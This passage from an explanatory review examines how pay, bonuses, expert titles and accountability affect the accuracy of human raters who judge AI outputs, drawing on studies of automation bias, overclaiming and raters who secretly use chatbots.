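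Compared with fixed pay, high stakes significantly raised the first measure and did not change the second. Low stakes did not significantly change the first and significantly lowered the second. People under pressure resisted bad advice more often on high-stakes reviews than on low-stakes ones, but they resisted it no better than people with fixed pay.

A simpler explanation for this pattern is that pressure just made people more willing to follow the AI. People under pressure changed 16.3% of their decisions after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% for people with fixed pay. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, so people who followed it more often would accept more good advice and more bad advice, and their accuracy would stay about the same.

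The effects were also tiny. The significant difference in AI reliance had a rank-biserial correlation of 0.023, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. An effect this small wouldn't normally be significant with 85 people, so the test probably counted each decision as if it came from a different person. In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction. High stakes no longer significantly improved AI reliance, and people at low stakes again resisted bad advice less often than people with fixed pay.

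In a later version of the paper, Haduong and Smith reported a new experiment with 302 people on Prolific. They tested time limits as well as money, and gave some participants explanations written by ChatGPT. Participants who lost 80 cents per error took 40% longer over their first decision, before they saw any advice, but their accuracy was largely unaffected. Some combinations of pressure and explanations improved the use of advice and others worsened it, so Haduong and Smith dropped the general claim that pressure helps.

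One of their analyses even links pressure to slightly lower accuracy (coefficient −0.016, p = .007). It combines the different kinds of pressure into one variable, so it can't isolate the effect of money. Another links pressure to lower self-reliance, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether this effect is significant.

### Why people take longer but don't find more errors

The DeepMind raters also seemed to take longer when they could earn a bonus, by about the same amount whatever they saw on the screen. So in both studies people appear to have responded to the money by taking more time, but the extra time didn't clearly make them more accurate.

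Far larger bonuses have also done little to improve accuracy. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong, such as problems where an irrelevant number pulls their estimate towards it. Students offered the highest bonus could earn more than a month's income. They took about 40% longer than students with no incentive, but their performance improved very little or not at all. They improved most on problems that were difficult because the first answer that came to mind was tempting. These students weren't working with AI, but the result makes it less likely that the other bonuses failed only because they were too small.

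Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found in experiments on Mechanical Turk that bonuses for good work improved proofreading but not every kind of task. They concluded that a bonus improves quality only if the task is "effort-responsive", meaning that workers can do it better by trying harder. For example, a proofreader who reads a page a second time will usually find more spelling mistakes. To work, bonuses had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact quality threshold for earning one mattered less.

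Suppose that out of 100 wrong AI answers, a rater notices 30 on a quick reading, could find another 30 by looking things up, and lacks the knowledge to recognise the other 40. A perfect incentive can raise the error detection rate from 30% to at most 60%. If the rater already looks most things up and finds 55 of the errors, the incentive can add only 5 percentage points. This could explain a small effect at DeepMind, where the raters without a bonus had already received some encouragement.

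Workers on these platforms have another reason to be careful. Ho and colleagues found that people on Mechanical Turk believe they may not be paid if their work is bad enough, so even fixed pay depends partly on quality. Rejected work can also disqualify them from future jobs. Recchia and colleagues' first study accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 97%, and Haduong and Smith required 95% on Mechanical Turk. Experiments that compare a bonus with fixed pay therefore compare a stronger incentive with a weaker one. A bonus might improve accuracy more among raters whose pay and future work don't currently depend on quality.

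Even on tasks where more effort can improve accuracy, raters have to direct that effort at the right things. Raters who never learn which of their ratings were wrong can't tell whether to search longer, check different claims or stop trusting a particular kind of source, so they may just reread the answer more slowly. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had plenty of time and good pay, but they often became more confident in a wrong answer.

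### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

When developers have no gold labels, they can base pay on other raters' answers. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared a range of financial and social incentives for Mechanical Turk workers answering questions about a website's content. Most of the incentives had weak effects, but workers were more accurate when a financial incentive also made them think about how others would answer.

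Two schemes did this. In one, workers stood to lose money if they disagreed with the majority. In the other, called the Bayesian truth serum, workers also predicted how other people would answer. The researchers told them that a formula based on these predictions would reward honest answers. Neither scheme gave workers new knowledge about the website. Imagining other people's answers may have made workers reconsider their own, or take the instructions more seriously.

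Paying for agreement is riskier when raters judge persuasive AI outputs. Suppose only one rater in five notices a certain error, and five raters judge the answer and earn a bonus for matching the majority. A rater who notices the error will match the majority 18% of the time by reporting it and 97% of the time by keeping quiet. The scheme would reward raters for sharing the most common mistake. It suits questions that most people get right with a little thought, but works badly for finding errors that only careful or knowledgeable people notice. The truth serum formula is meant to avoid this problem by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted, even if they are in the minority. But few raters will understand the formula, so they have to trust the researchers' claim that honest answers earn more.

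### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

A rater can also earn more by having a chatbot do the work. Raters who are paid per rating can finish more ratings this way, and an accuracy bonus may make using a chatbot more tempting. On the full set of DeepMind sentences, the AI fact-checker scored well above 80% and the average rater scored below 80%. If a developer offered a bonus for 80% accuracy on that set, secretly copying such a tool's answers would be the easiest way to get it.

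The copied ratings might be more accurate on average, but the developer would lose the independent human judgment it was paying for. If many raters use the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes, which a majority vote won't remove. The damage is worst when the chatbot resembles the system under evaluation, because it may approve the errors that the developer hired people to catch.

The best measurements of this behaviour come from writing tasks. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model to summarise a text when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use one, and blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) surveyed participants from an online research platform, and 34% said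 they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. People may underreport this, and chatbots have become more capable since.

Neither figure measures how often raters let a chatbot choose their ratings. That rate may be higher, because choosing between two answers leaves no text that could give the rater away, or lower, because clicking a button is already quick. Neither study shows whether an accuracy bonus makes the problem worse.

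Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of the submissions to their first two experiments on incentives because workers had failed attention checks, were distracted, or had used AI to answer the open questions. They don't report how many they rejected for each reason. The remaining workers were probably more conscientious than average, which could make a bonus look less effective than it would be in an ordinary pool of raters.

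Recchia and colleagues prohibited chatbots in their second study but let participants pass the work to another person, which at least one freelancer did. They also asked participants to record their screens while researching. Recording makes cheating harder, but someone has to watch the recordings, and a participant can still use a chatbot on a phone. Developers who offer raters a large bonus for accuracy would need similar checks to know who did the work.

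## Telling raters that they are experts

Real experts know which claims in their field tend to be wrong and where to check them. A rater assigned a role such as expert, auditor or critic gets only the title and perhaps a few sentences about what the role involves.

In most workplaces, title and expertise go together, so the effect of the title alone is hard to measure. If a company promotes its best raters to "senior reviewer" and they then catch more errors than their colleagues, the reason may be that they were already better. To isolate the title's effect, an experimenter would have to give the title to some raters at random and score everyone against the same gold labels.

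No published experiment seems to have assigned the role of expert, auditor or critic to people judging AI outputs. The evidence on assigned roles is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from psychology experiments that did not involve AI.

### Experiments that varied something other than the rater's role

*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of telling raters that they are experts. Its US participants, recruited on Prolific, rated texts from four AI models on three tasks without knowing which model wrote which text. When they had to select a model, a random half of the design framed the choice around personal use and the other half around beauty. This changed how people approached the judgment, but neither frame gave them a role, and a preference between texts has no gold label against which to measure accuracy.

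Other experiments attached the label to the text or the AI instead of the rater. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants evaluated arguments that were labelled with different kinds of author. Among the 415 who correctly identified their label, the average overall evaluation was 3.90 when the label named a human author and 3.14 when it named an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and attributed the score to either a person or an AI. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) varied the AI's role in a decision task with 140 participants.

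Studies of real specialists don't answer the question either, because the specialists usually all get the same instructions. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts from Taiwanese universities checked AI scores for teaching videos, after the researchers had replaced some of the scores with deliberately wrong ones. The researchers told all 12 to "verify, don't copy", so we can't tell how much that instruction helped.

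### How a title could change ratings

Telling raters that they are experts could make them check more carefully, trust their own judgment more, defer less to an AI assistant, or apply a stricter standard before calling an output correct. Each change would affect the two error measures differently.

| Change in the rater | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
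| Checks harder | Rises | Stays level or falls | More time, more searches |
| Trusts own view more | Could go either way | Could go either way | Fewer searches, fewer "can't tell" answers |
| Defers less to an AI assistant | Depends on the assistant's mistakes | Depends on the assistant's mistakes | More disagreement with the assistant |
| Demands more before saying "correct" | Rises | Rises | More rejections overall |

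The first row holds only on tasks where more effort improves accuracy.

More confidence can raise a rater's score without improving their judgment. Under scoring like Jain and colleagues', where "Can't confidently assess" counts as incorrect, a rater with an expert title might guess because they are embarrassed to choose that option. Some guesses would be right, so accuracy would go up, but the developer would no longer learn when the rater didn't know.

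Deferring less to the assistant makes raters more accurate when it is wrong, but less accurate when it is right. A flattering title could add to the overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found in their fact-checkers, which would reduce accuracy in a similar setting. It might help where raters approve whatever the assistant approves.

The wording of the title probably matters too. "Expert" suggests someone who knows the answer, while "auditor" and "critic" suggest someone who finds faults. A rater whom the developer calls an auditor may also infer that the outputs contain many errors, because otherwise the developer wouldn't need an auditor. A rater who believes this can reasonably reject more outputs, but the belief is wrong if most of the outputs are fine.

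### Separating skill from strictness

Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to human oversight, distinguishes a rater's skill from their strictness. The theory assumes that every output seems wrong to the rater to some degree. Incorrect outputs tend to seem more wrong than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The rater rejects any output that seems more wrong than some cut-off.

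Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If the impressions in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, then

d′ = z(*D*) − z(*F*),

where *D* is the error detection rate, *F* is the false rejection rate, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A rater who can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones rejects both equally often and has a d′ of 0. Moving the cut-off changes *D* and *F* together and leaves d′ alone.

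Suppose that raters without a title catch 60% of errors and reject 10% of correct outputs. After the developer calls them auditors, they catch 75% and reject 20%. Their d′ is 1.53 (0.25 + 1.28) before the change and 1.51 (0.67 + 0.84) after it, so the title has made them stricter but no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. The last row of the table shows raters who did get better at this, with a d′ of 2 and no increase in false rejections.

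| Raters | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ | Accuracy if 15% of outputs are wrong | Accuracy if half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No title | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 85.5% | 75% |
| Stricter | 75% | 20% | 1.5 | 79% | 77.5% |
| More skilled | 76% | 10% | 2.0 | 88% | 83% |

The stricter raters, who were given the title, score lower on accuracy than the untitled ones in one test and higher in the other. When 60 of 400 outputs are wrong, the title leads raters to catch 9 more errors but reject 34 more correct outputs. When 200 of 400 are wrong, they catch 30 more errors and reject 20 more correct outputs. The title has no net effect on accuracy when 40% of the outputs are wrong. Two research teams could therefore give the same title to the same kind of rater and correctly report opposite effects on accuracy.

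This matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers often include far more errors than raters would see at work, as Haduong and Smith did with their hotel reviews. An expert title could improve accuracy in a test where half the outputs are wrong, but the same title would lower accuracy by about 6 percentage points if a developer then used it on outputs that are 85% correct.

Strictness can still be useful when missed errors do a lot of harm. In the set with 60 wrong outputs, telling raters they are experts reduces total harm if missing an error is more than about 3.8 times as harmful as rejecting a correct output (34 divided by 9). But a developer who only wants strictness can ask raters to reject anything they doubt instead of telling them they are experts.

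Showing that d′ is unchanged also takes a lot of data. If each condition had 400 independent ratings, 60 of them for wrong outputs, the margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about ±0.5. An experiment of that size could barely detect the improvement in the last row of the table. Calculating d′ this way also assumes normal curves, which may not fit raters who miss errors because they lack one specific fact.

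### Wearing a doctor's coat

The best-known evidence that a symbol of expertise improves attention comes from experiments on clothing. In *Enclothed cognition*, Adam and Galinsky (2012) proposed that the symbolic meaning of clothes affects how the wearer thinks. They first asked 38 people on Mechanical Turk what they associated with a white lab coat, and the answers included attentiveness and carefulness. They then ran three experiments on students to test whether wearing one made people more attentive.

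In the first, 58 students named the colour of words as quickly as they could (a Stroop task). On 20 of the 50 trials, the word conflicted with its colour (e.g. "RED" in blue letters). Students in lab coats made about half as many errors on these conflicting trials as students in their own clothes (p = .04), and took no longer. Both groups made errors on fewer than one in ten conflicting trials, so the difference was at most about one error per student.

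The second experiment, with 74 students, tested whether the coat's meaning mattered. Everyone looked for four small differences in each of four pairs of pictures. One group wore a coat described as a doctor's, another wore the same coat described as a painter's, and the third only saw a doctor's coat lying on a table. Those who wore the "doctor's" coat found more differences than either other group (p = .01 for both comparisons).

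The third experiment, with 99 students, is more relevant to job titles. One group wrote an essay about how a doctor's coat represented them personally, and had the coat on the desk throughout but didn't wear it. These students found more differences than those wearing a painter's coat (p = .04) and fewer than those wearing a doctor's coat (p = .04). Online raters who are given a title are most like this group, because they can identify with the position but don't wear a uniform.

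Even if these effects were real, we couldn't tell from them whether raters had become more skilled or just stricter, because the picture task had no equivalent of a correct output that someone might wrongly reject. Participants also knew that each pair contained exactly four differences, so they had reason to keep looking until they found all four, but a rater judging an AI answer doesn't know how many errors it contains, or whether it contains any.

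The results also look fragile. Each group had roughly 20 to 35 people, and most of the key p-values lie between .01 and .04. A real effect that is large enough to detect reliably usually produces some much smaller p-values.

Burns, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *An Old Task in New Clothes*, ran a preregistered replication of the Stroop experiment and found no effect of the lab coat. They concluded that any effect is too small for the original experiment to have detected reliably. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain this result, because their experiment detected other expected effects as small as 7 milliseconds. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of replication attempts, lists one failed replication of Adam and Galinsky's paper and no successful ones.

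Adam and Galinsky then reviewed the wider research on clothing with Horton in *Evaluating the Evidence for Enclothed Cognition* (Horton et al., 2023), analysing 105 effects from 40 studies with 3,789 participants in total. They found reasons to doubt the early studies, including possible selective reporting, but concluded that studies published after 2015 contain real evidence that clothes influence thought, feeling and behaviour. Adam and Galinsky had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though they were also willing to question their own early work.

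Young (2023), in *Enclothed cognition brushes up well*, an article for the British Psychological Society, adds that the average effect was small to moderate and that most of the studies had too few participants. The outcomes included feeling more powerful in heeled shoes. An average across such outcomes is weak evidence about whether a lab coat helps anyone find errors, and weaker evidence about whether the words "you are an expert" would.

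### Feeling expert and becoming closed-minded

Calling raters experts could also make them less willing to reconsider. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that social norms entitle experts to be relatively dogmatic, and that people who feel expert act accordingly. They called this the earned dogmatism effect. According to a WVAS radio report (2015) on the underlying idea, people whom others label as experts may take on a role that calls for them to sound confident.

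The experiments made people feel like experts in several ways. In one, described in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people on Mechanical Turk took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge quiz. Like an unearned title, an easy quiz lets people feel knowledgeable without teaching them much, although a good score seems to provide evidence of ability and a title may not. Ottati and colleagues concluded that feeling like an expert made people more closed-minded.

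Robert Calin-Jageman published direct replications in 2018 and found that this effect occurs with only some ways of making people feel expert. Whether raters show it might therefore depend on whether they are called "auditors" or "experts". Earlier research on people with real political knowledge also found no consistent link with open-mindedness, according to *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition* (Ottati, Wilson and colleagues, 2018).

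Closed-mindedness would matter most for raters who have to look things up. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* reports two studies in which more dogmatic people were slightly less willing to seek further information, even though their first decisions were about as accurate as other people's. Dogmatism and information-seeking shared only about 1% of their variation. The finding is also a correlation between existing traits, so it doesn't show that making people feel more expert would make them search less.

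*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* provides some experimental evidence on deference. Researchers made participants feel less knowledgeable, and these participants then revised their views on economic issues more in response to economists than in response to the public. This happened even when what they felt ignorant about was unrelated to the issue. If the reverse also holds, raters who overestimate their own knowledge would take less notice of a good adviser, and possibly of a good AI assistant.

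In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants solved logic problems with advice from an AI that was right four times out of six. Some first worked through four practice problems with feedback on their performance. The researchers argue that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI. They did not assign anyone a title, but the finding suggests that developers who want raters to use an assistant well should be wary of telling them they are better than they are.

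### Recognising things that don't exist

Chatbots sometimes invent a reference, a legal case or a technical term. A rater can catch this only by noticing that the item is unfamiliar or by looking it up, and feeling like an expert may make the rater less likely to do either.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, studied overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist. They asked people how much they knew about personal finance and how familiar they were with various financial concepts, some of them made up. People who rated their own knowledge highly claimed to know more of the made-up concepts, whatever their actual knowledge. Warning participants that some concepts were made up didn't weaken this relationship, so showing off is unlikely to explain it.

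These comparisons could reflect a difference in personality, but another of the studies was an experiment. It boosted some participants' sense of their own expertise in geography, which led them to claim familiarity with places that don't exist. A rater would make the equivalent mistake by marking an answer as correct because an invented citation in it sounds familiar. An expert title could thus lower the error detection rate, the opposite effect of a stricter standard.

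Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) later studied the separate effects of real knowledge and feeling like an expert. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, they combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of nonexistent terms in it. This effect was modest, and strongest among people who also saw themselves as experts. But feeling like an expert itself encouraged overclaiming. Telling raters that they are experts could therefore increase overclaiming, because it can make them feel more expert without adding to their knowledge.

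Knowledgeable people also made these judgments more automatically, while less knowledgeable people tended to deliberate. Atir and colleagues suggest that some of them may have talked themselves into a false sense of familiarity by deliberating. If so, an expert title could backfire when it leads an untrained rater to think harder instead of searching for information.

The overclaiming results come from one group of researchers, and pooling their own studies doesn't replace an independent replication. Their participants also couldn't look up the terms. A rater with a search engine can look for an invented citation in a few seconds, but may not do so if being called an expert has convinced them they don't need to.

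## Having to explain or answer for a rating

An expert title doesn't necessarily make a rater accountable for their ratings. In the definition psychologists quote most often, by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, people are accountable if they expect that they may have to justify what they think, feel or do to others. Sluga points out in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability in laboratory experiments, that other definitions leave out justification and require only that someone will evaluate people's work and can reward or punish them for it.

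Raters face both kinds of accountability. A developer may compare ratings with gold labels and drop the worst raters without asking for an explanation, or a supervisor may go through a rater's decisions one by one and ask the rater to explain them.

A rater might answer to a supervisor, a safety team, another rater or the person whom the output affects. They might learn about this before starting work or only after finishing. The consequences also vary, and Sluga notes that they don't have to be immediate or material, because people care about their reputation. An employee who sees the same supervisor every week has much more of a reputation to protect than an anonymous online worker, although a bad review can still lose the worker future jobs.

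### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the early experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before forming an opinion, and when they have to answer to an audience that

- has views they don't know,
- wants an accurate answer,
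- cares how they reached their judgment more than which judgment they reached,
- is reasonably well informed, and
- has a legitimate reason for asking.

The first condition follows from Tetlock's social contingency model. As Sluga describes it, the model gives most weight to two motives, winning other people's approval and avoiding mental work. If people know what the audience thinks, they can satisfy both motives by agreeing with it, since an audience seldom demands rigorous arguments for its own opinion. If they don't know, they have to think of the objections that different people might raise, and in doing so they may find a real flaw in their reasoning.

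In an early experiment, Tetlock asked people to take positions on controversial social issues. People who knew their audience's views shifted their answers towards those views. Among those who didn't know, the thoughts they wrote down in private were more complex and gave more weight to competing considerations.

Similarly, managers who rate their staff and then have to face them tend to give ratings that are too high, because they know which ratings the staff would like. Raters of AI outputs could easily face the same pressure. If they know that the person reviewing their work hopes a model will pass so that it can be released next week, they can please the reviewer by accepting doubtful answers. If the reviewer works for a team whose job is to find faults, they can please the reviewer by rejecting doubtful answers. Accountability would make raters more lenient in the first case and stricter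 in the second, without making them any better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Raters may shift their standards unintentionally, since people can move towards an audience's views without planning to.

One remedy is to have raters also answer to a second audience that wants the opposite of what the first wants. Some companies do this with calibration committees, which review managers' ratings of their staff. A developer could also hide from raters which answer it prefers, or which of two models produced each answer.

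The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn about it. Tetlock found that it reduced people's tendency to give too much weight to whatever they read first, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment. Telling people afterwards can backfire, because those who have already committed themselves look for arguments in their own favour. Several experiments found that they also put more resources into a failing decision, although Sluga cites a later attempt that failed to replicate this effect. A developer who plans to question raters about their work should therefore probably tell them before they rate the first item.

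Most of this research is about opinions, personnel decisions and investments rather than AI outputs. The conditions should still apply reasonably well to AI outputs, because they depend on what people expect from an audience and not on what they are judging.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Under process accountability, raters have to justify how they reached a judgment. Under outcome accountability, all that counts is whether the judgment proved right.

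Experimenters usually create process accountability by telling people in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning, in writing or in something like an interview. Sluga found that experimenters create outcome accountability in two ways. In a study by Chang and colleagues, negotiators had to write a report defending the deal they got. In a study by Dalla Via and colleagues, people making an investment decision didn't have to explain anything and knew that only the result would count. The second method is close to an accuracy bonus, except that the reward might be praise instead of money.

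The case for outcome accountability is that the organisation wants correct ratings, and a good argument doesn't make a wrong rating useful. But results also depend on things raters can't control, so judging raters by results rewards luck. Suppose a supervisor checks 20 ratings from each of two raters, one who is right 85% of the time and one who is right 75% of the time. The less accurate rater will do at least as well as the other in about 27% of such checks. The supervisor also needs gold labels, which are often missing for the hardest questions.

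Process accountability doesn't need gold labels, because a supervisor can often see that a rater never opened the source they cite, even without knowing the right answer. This makes it attractive for outputs that are difficult to judge. But raters may learn to write good explanations instead of making good judgments. A chatbot can now write a convincing justification for either verdict in a few seconds, so an explanation is no longer proof that anyone thought about the rating.

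Explanations also take time. If a rating takes three minutes and a written justification another two, justifying every rating cuts a rater's output from 20 ratings an hour to 12. The developer could instead ask for a justification on a random tenth of the items, after the rater has submitted the rating, which would keep output at nearly 19 an hour. Raters who know this in advance have some reason to be ready to justify every rating, though a one-in-ten chance of being asked may motivate them less than a certainty.

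### Early experiments with automated aids

In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated cockpits to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow the aid's instruction even though better information contradicts it.

Both have equivalents in rating. For example, an AI assistant might highlight suspicious claims in a chatbot's answer. A rater who reads only the highlighted claims will miss any error the assistant missed, which lowers the error detection rate. A rater who rejects every highlighted claim will also reject the correct claims that the assistant highlighted by mistake, which raises the false rejection rate.

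*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, shows how common these errors were among students. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

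The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one student followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six.

These students didn't trust the aid blindly, since they thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. As in the economic model of checking, relying on the aid was a sensible way to get most events right, but students still made errors on about half of the 12 events where the aid failed.

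Accountability seemed to reduce automation bias in some studies. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show the bias in a simulated cockpit. But people who see themselves as accountable may simply be more careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) addressed this problem by making students accountable. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found no significant effect of assigned accountability among airline pilots.

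*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a related experiment in which 52 undergraduates had to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were held accountable. This is consistent with accountability making people check an unreliable aid. But each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the difference could easily have disappeared by chance.

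Trying harder was almost certain to help in the cockpit task, as it is when tracing a route through a maze, because the correct information was always on the screen and took only a glance to check. Many AI outputs are much harder to check.

### Checking the work of generative AI

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence, from six experiments with 1,370 participants in total. In each experiment, participants imagined doing an office job and reviewed text or a schedule from an AI system, in which the researchers had planted at least one error. Participants had the correct information in front of them. The task is close to rating because they had to judge whether an AI output was right.

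In the first experiment, for example, participants worked for a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two were accurate. One wrongly described the shop as open 24 hours a day, and another advertised free shipping on every order when it applied only to orders over $50.

Participants in the high-accountability group were told that they were responsible for checking everything thoroughly, that a manager would review the posts, and that they would have to justify their decisions. Those in the low-accountability group were told that they were responsible only for basic checks and that the posts could go to the client without a manager's review. Because the two groups were also given different instructions about how carefully to check, a difference between them might come from those instructions alone.

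Le and Kunz mainly studied what they call AI complacency, the tendency to deliberately leave AI output unchecked. In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency. The researchers' other measures varied between experiments.

| Experiment | AI output with a planted error | Other outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Two of four social media posts | Observed: accepted or rejected each post |
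| 1B | Summary of customer feedback | Observed: accepted or rejected it |
| 2 | Promotional email for a car dealer | Observed: accepted or rejected it |
| 3 | Refund report | Stated: willingness to check AI output |
| 4 | Clinic schedule | Stated: willingness to check AI output |
| 5 | Letter about a warranty claim | Stated: tendency to trust wrong AI output |

Only the first three, with about 600 participants, show whether people caught the errors. All 160 participants in Experiment 1B worked in retail, the industry in the scenario.

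### Did accountable people catch more errors?

In these three experiments, people with higher complacency scores were more likely to accept the wrong outputs. In the first, they were no more likely to accept the two accurate posts, so people with low scores seem to have been better at telling wrong posts from right ones, rather than just rejecting more posts overall.

But this only links complacency with errors, and to find out what accountability did, we also need the link between accountability and errors. Le and Kunz split that link into two parts. The indirect part runs through complacency (people feel less accountable, so they check less, so they accept more errors), and the direct part is everything else. The next table adds the two parts. Its numbers are changes in the log-odds of accepting the error for each one-point decrease in how accountable people felt, so a positive number means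 that people who felt less accountable accepted the error more often.

| Planted error | Through complacency | Direct | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop open around the clock | +0.16 | +0.01 | +0.17 |
| Free shipping on every order | +0.14 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| Customer feedback summary | +0.11 | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Car dealer's email | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.18 |

All four indirect effects are statistically significant, and none of the direct effects is. The total effects are small and inconsistent. A change of 0.17 would raise the chance of accepting an error from 50% to 54%. For the free-shipping post, the total effect has the wrong sign, which would mean people who felt less accountable accepted the error slightly less often. The experiments therefore give good reason to think that people who check less miss more errors, but only weak reason to think that accountability makes people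 miss fewer.

These calculations also use how accountable people said they felt, not the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them. Conscientious people probably feel more accountable and also check more, whatever they are told. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups, but comparing people by how accountable they feel does not. In the first experiment, the instructions barely changed how accountable people felt, with averages of 6.07 in the high-accountability group and 5.63 in the other. The article doesn't report the simplest test, which would be to compare how many people in each group accepted the wrong outputs.

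Le and Kunz also argue that accountability works through complacency rather than overreliance, by which they mean a belief that the AI knows better. In their second experiment, people who felt less accountable were more complacent but didn't hold this belief more strongly. Only the effect through complacency was significant, but it didn't differ significantly from the effect through the belief. A manager's review could plausibly make people check more without changing their opinion of the AI, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

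### Busy raters, shared work and company procedures

The third experiment varied the difficulty of the work. Participants reviewed an AI report on a customer's refund request. The report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Some participants read a detailed five-step refund procedure and others a simplified one. Some also read that they had several other urgent tasks.

The link between feeling unaccountable and complacency was strongest when the procedure was complex and the workload high.

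| Procedure | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Complex | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.37 differs significantly from zero. If the pattern is real, accountability affects raters most when they are busy with complicated material, as many professional raters are, plausibly because people with plenty of time and an easy task may check anyway. But the evidence for the pattern only just reaches significance, and participants only read about the other urgent tasks and didn't have to do them. Real overload might have the opposite effect, because a rater who has no time to check properly can't do so, however much they fear the manager's questions. We also can't tell from the experiment whether busy participants caught fewer errors, because the reported outcomes are complacency and willingness to check.

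In the fourth experiment, about a clinic's appointments, participants with high complacency scores were less willing to check AI output if they read that their work was part of a team's, but not if they read that they worked alone. Le and Kunz explain this by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a job to others who could also do it. This is a concern for developers who collect several ratings of each output and take the majority, because raters who know that four other people will see the same answer may each assume that someone else will check the difficult part. However, participants in the team condition also read that their errors could disrupt the whole team, while the others read that errors would have little impact, so teamwork was not the only difference between the conditions.

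The fifth experiment compared process and outcome accountability. Participants reviewed a letter in which the AI blamed a television fault on the customer's power supply, although the diagnostic report indicated that the television itself might be defective. People with higher complacency scores were more inclined to trust wrong AI output under process accountability (0.43, significant), but not under outcome accountability (−0.09). Le and Kunz therefore recommend holding employees accountable for outcomes.

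The two pairs of researchers mean different things by "process", so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that people think best when the audience cares about process. In most of the older experiments, people under process accountability had to explain their reasoning. In this experiment, they learned that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedure for reviewing claims, whatever the result. Someone can follow a procedure exactly without thinking, and a developer that audits raters on whether they completed every step in the guidelines may get raters who do this. The experiment doesn't show that asking raters to explain their reasoning is a mistake.

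Outcome accountability also had an unusual meaning here, since the outcomes included customer satisfaction and the company's interests. A company might have an interest in rejecting a valid warranty claim. The study again measured people's stated tendency, not how many wrong letters they approved.

### Answering to a person or to ChatGPT

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check people's work because it is cheap. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid three graduate students $6,480 to grade the work in their experiment, while ChatGPT graded the same work for $11.67. If raters care less about a machine's opinion than a person's, using AI to save money may lower the quality of their work.

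The researchers asked 208 US workers on Prolific to write captions for 20 photographs. The workers did not rate AI outputs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about raters. About half knew that a graduate would grade their captions, and the rest knew that ChatGPT would. Everyone earned $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph, so both groups had the same money at stake.

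| Result | Graded by a person | Graded by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
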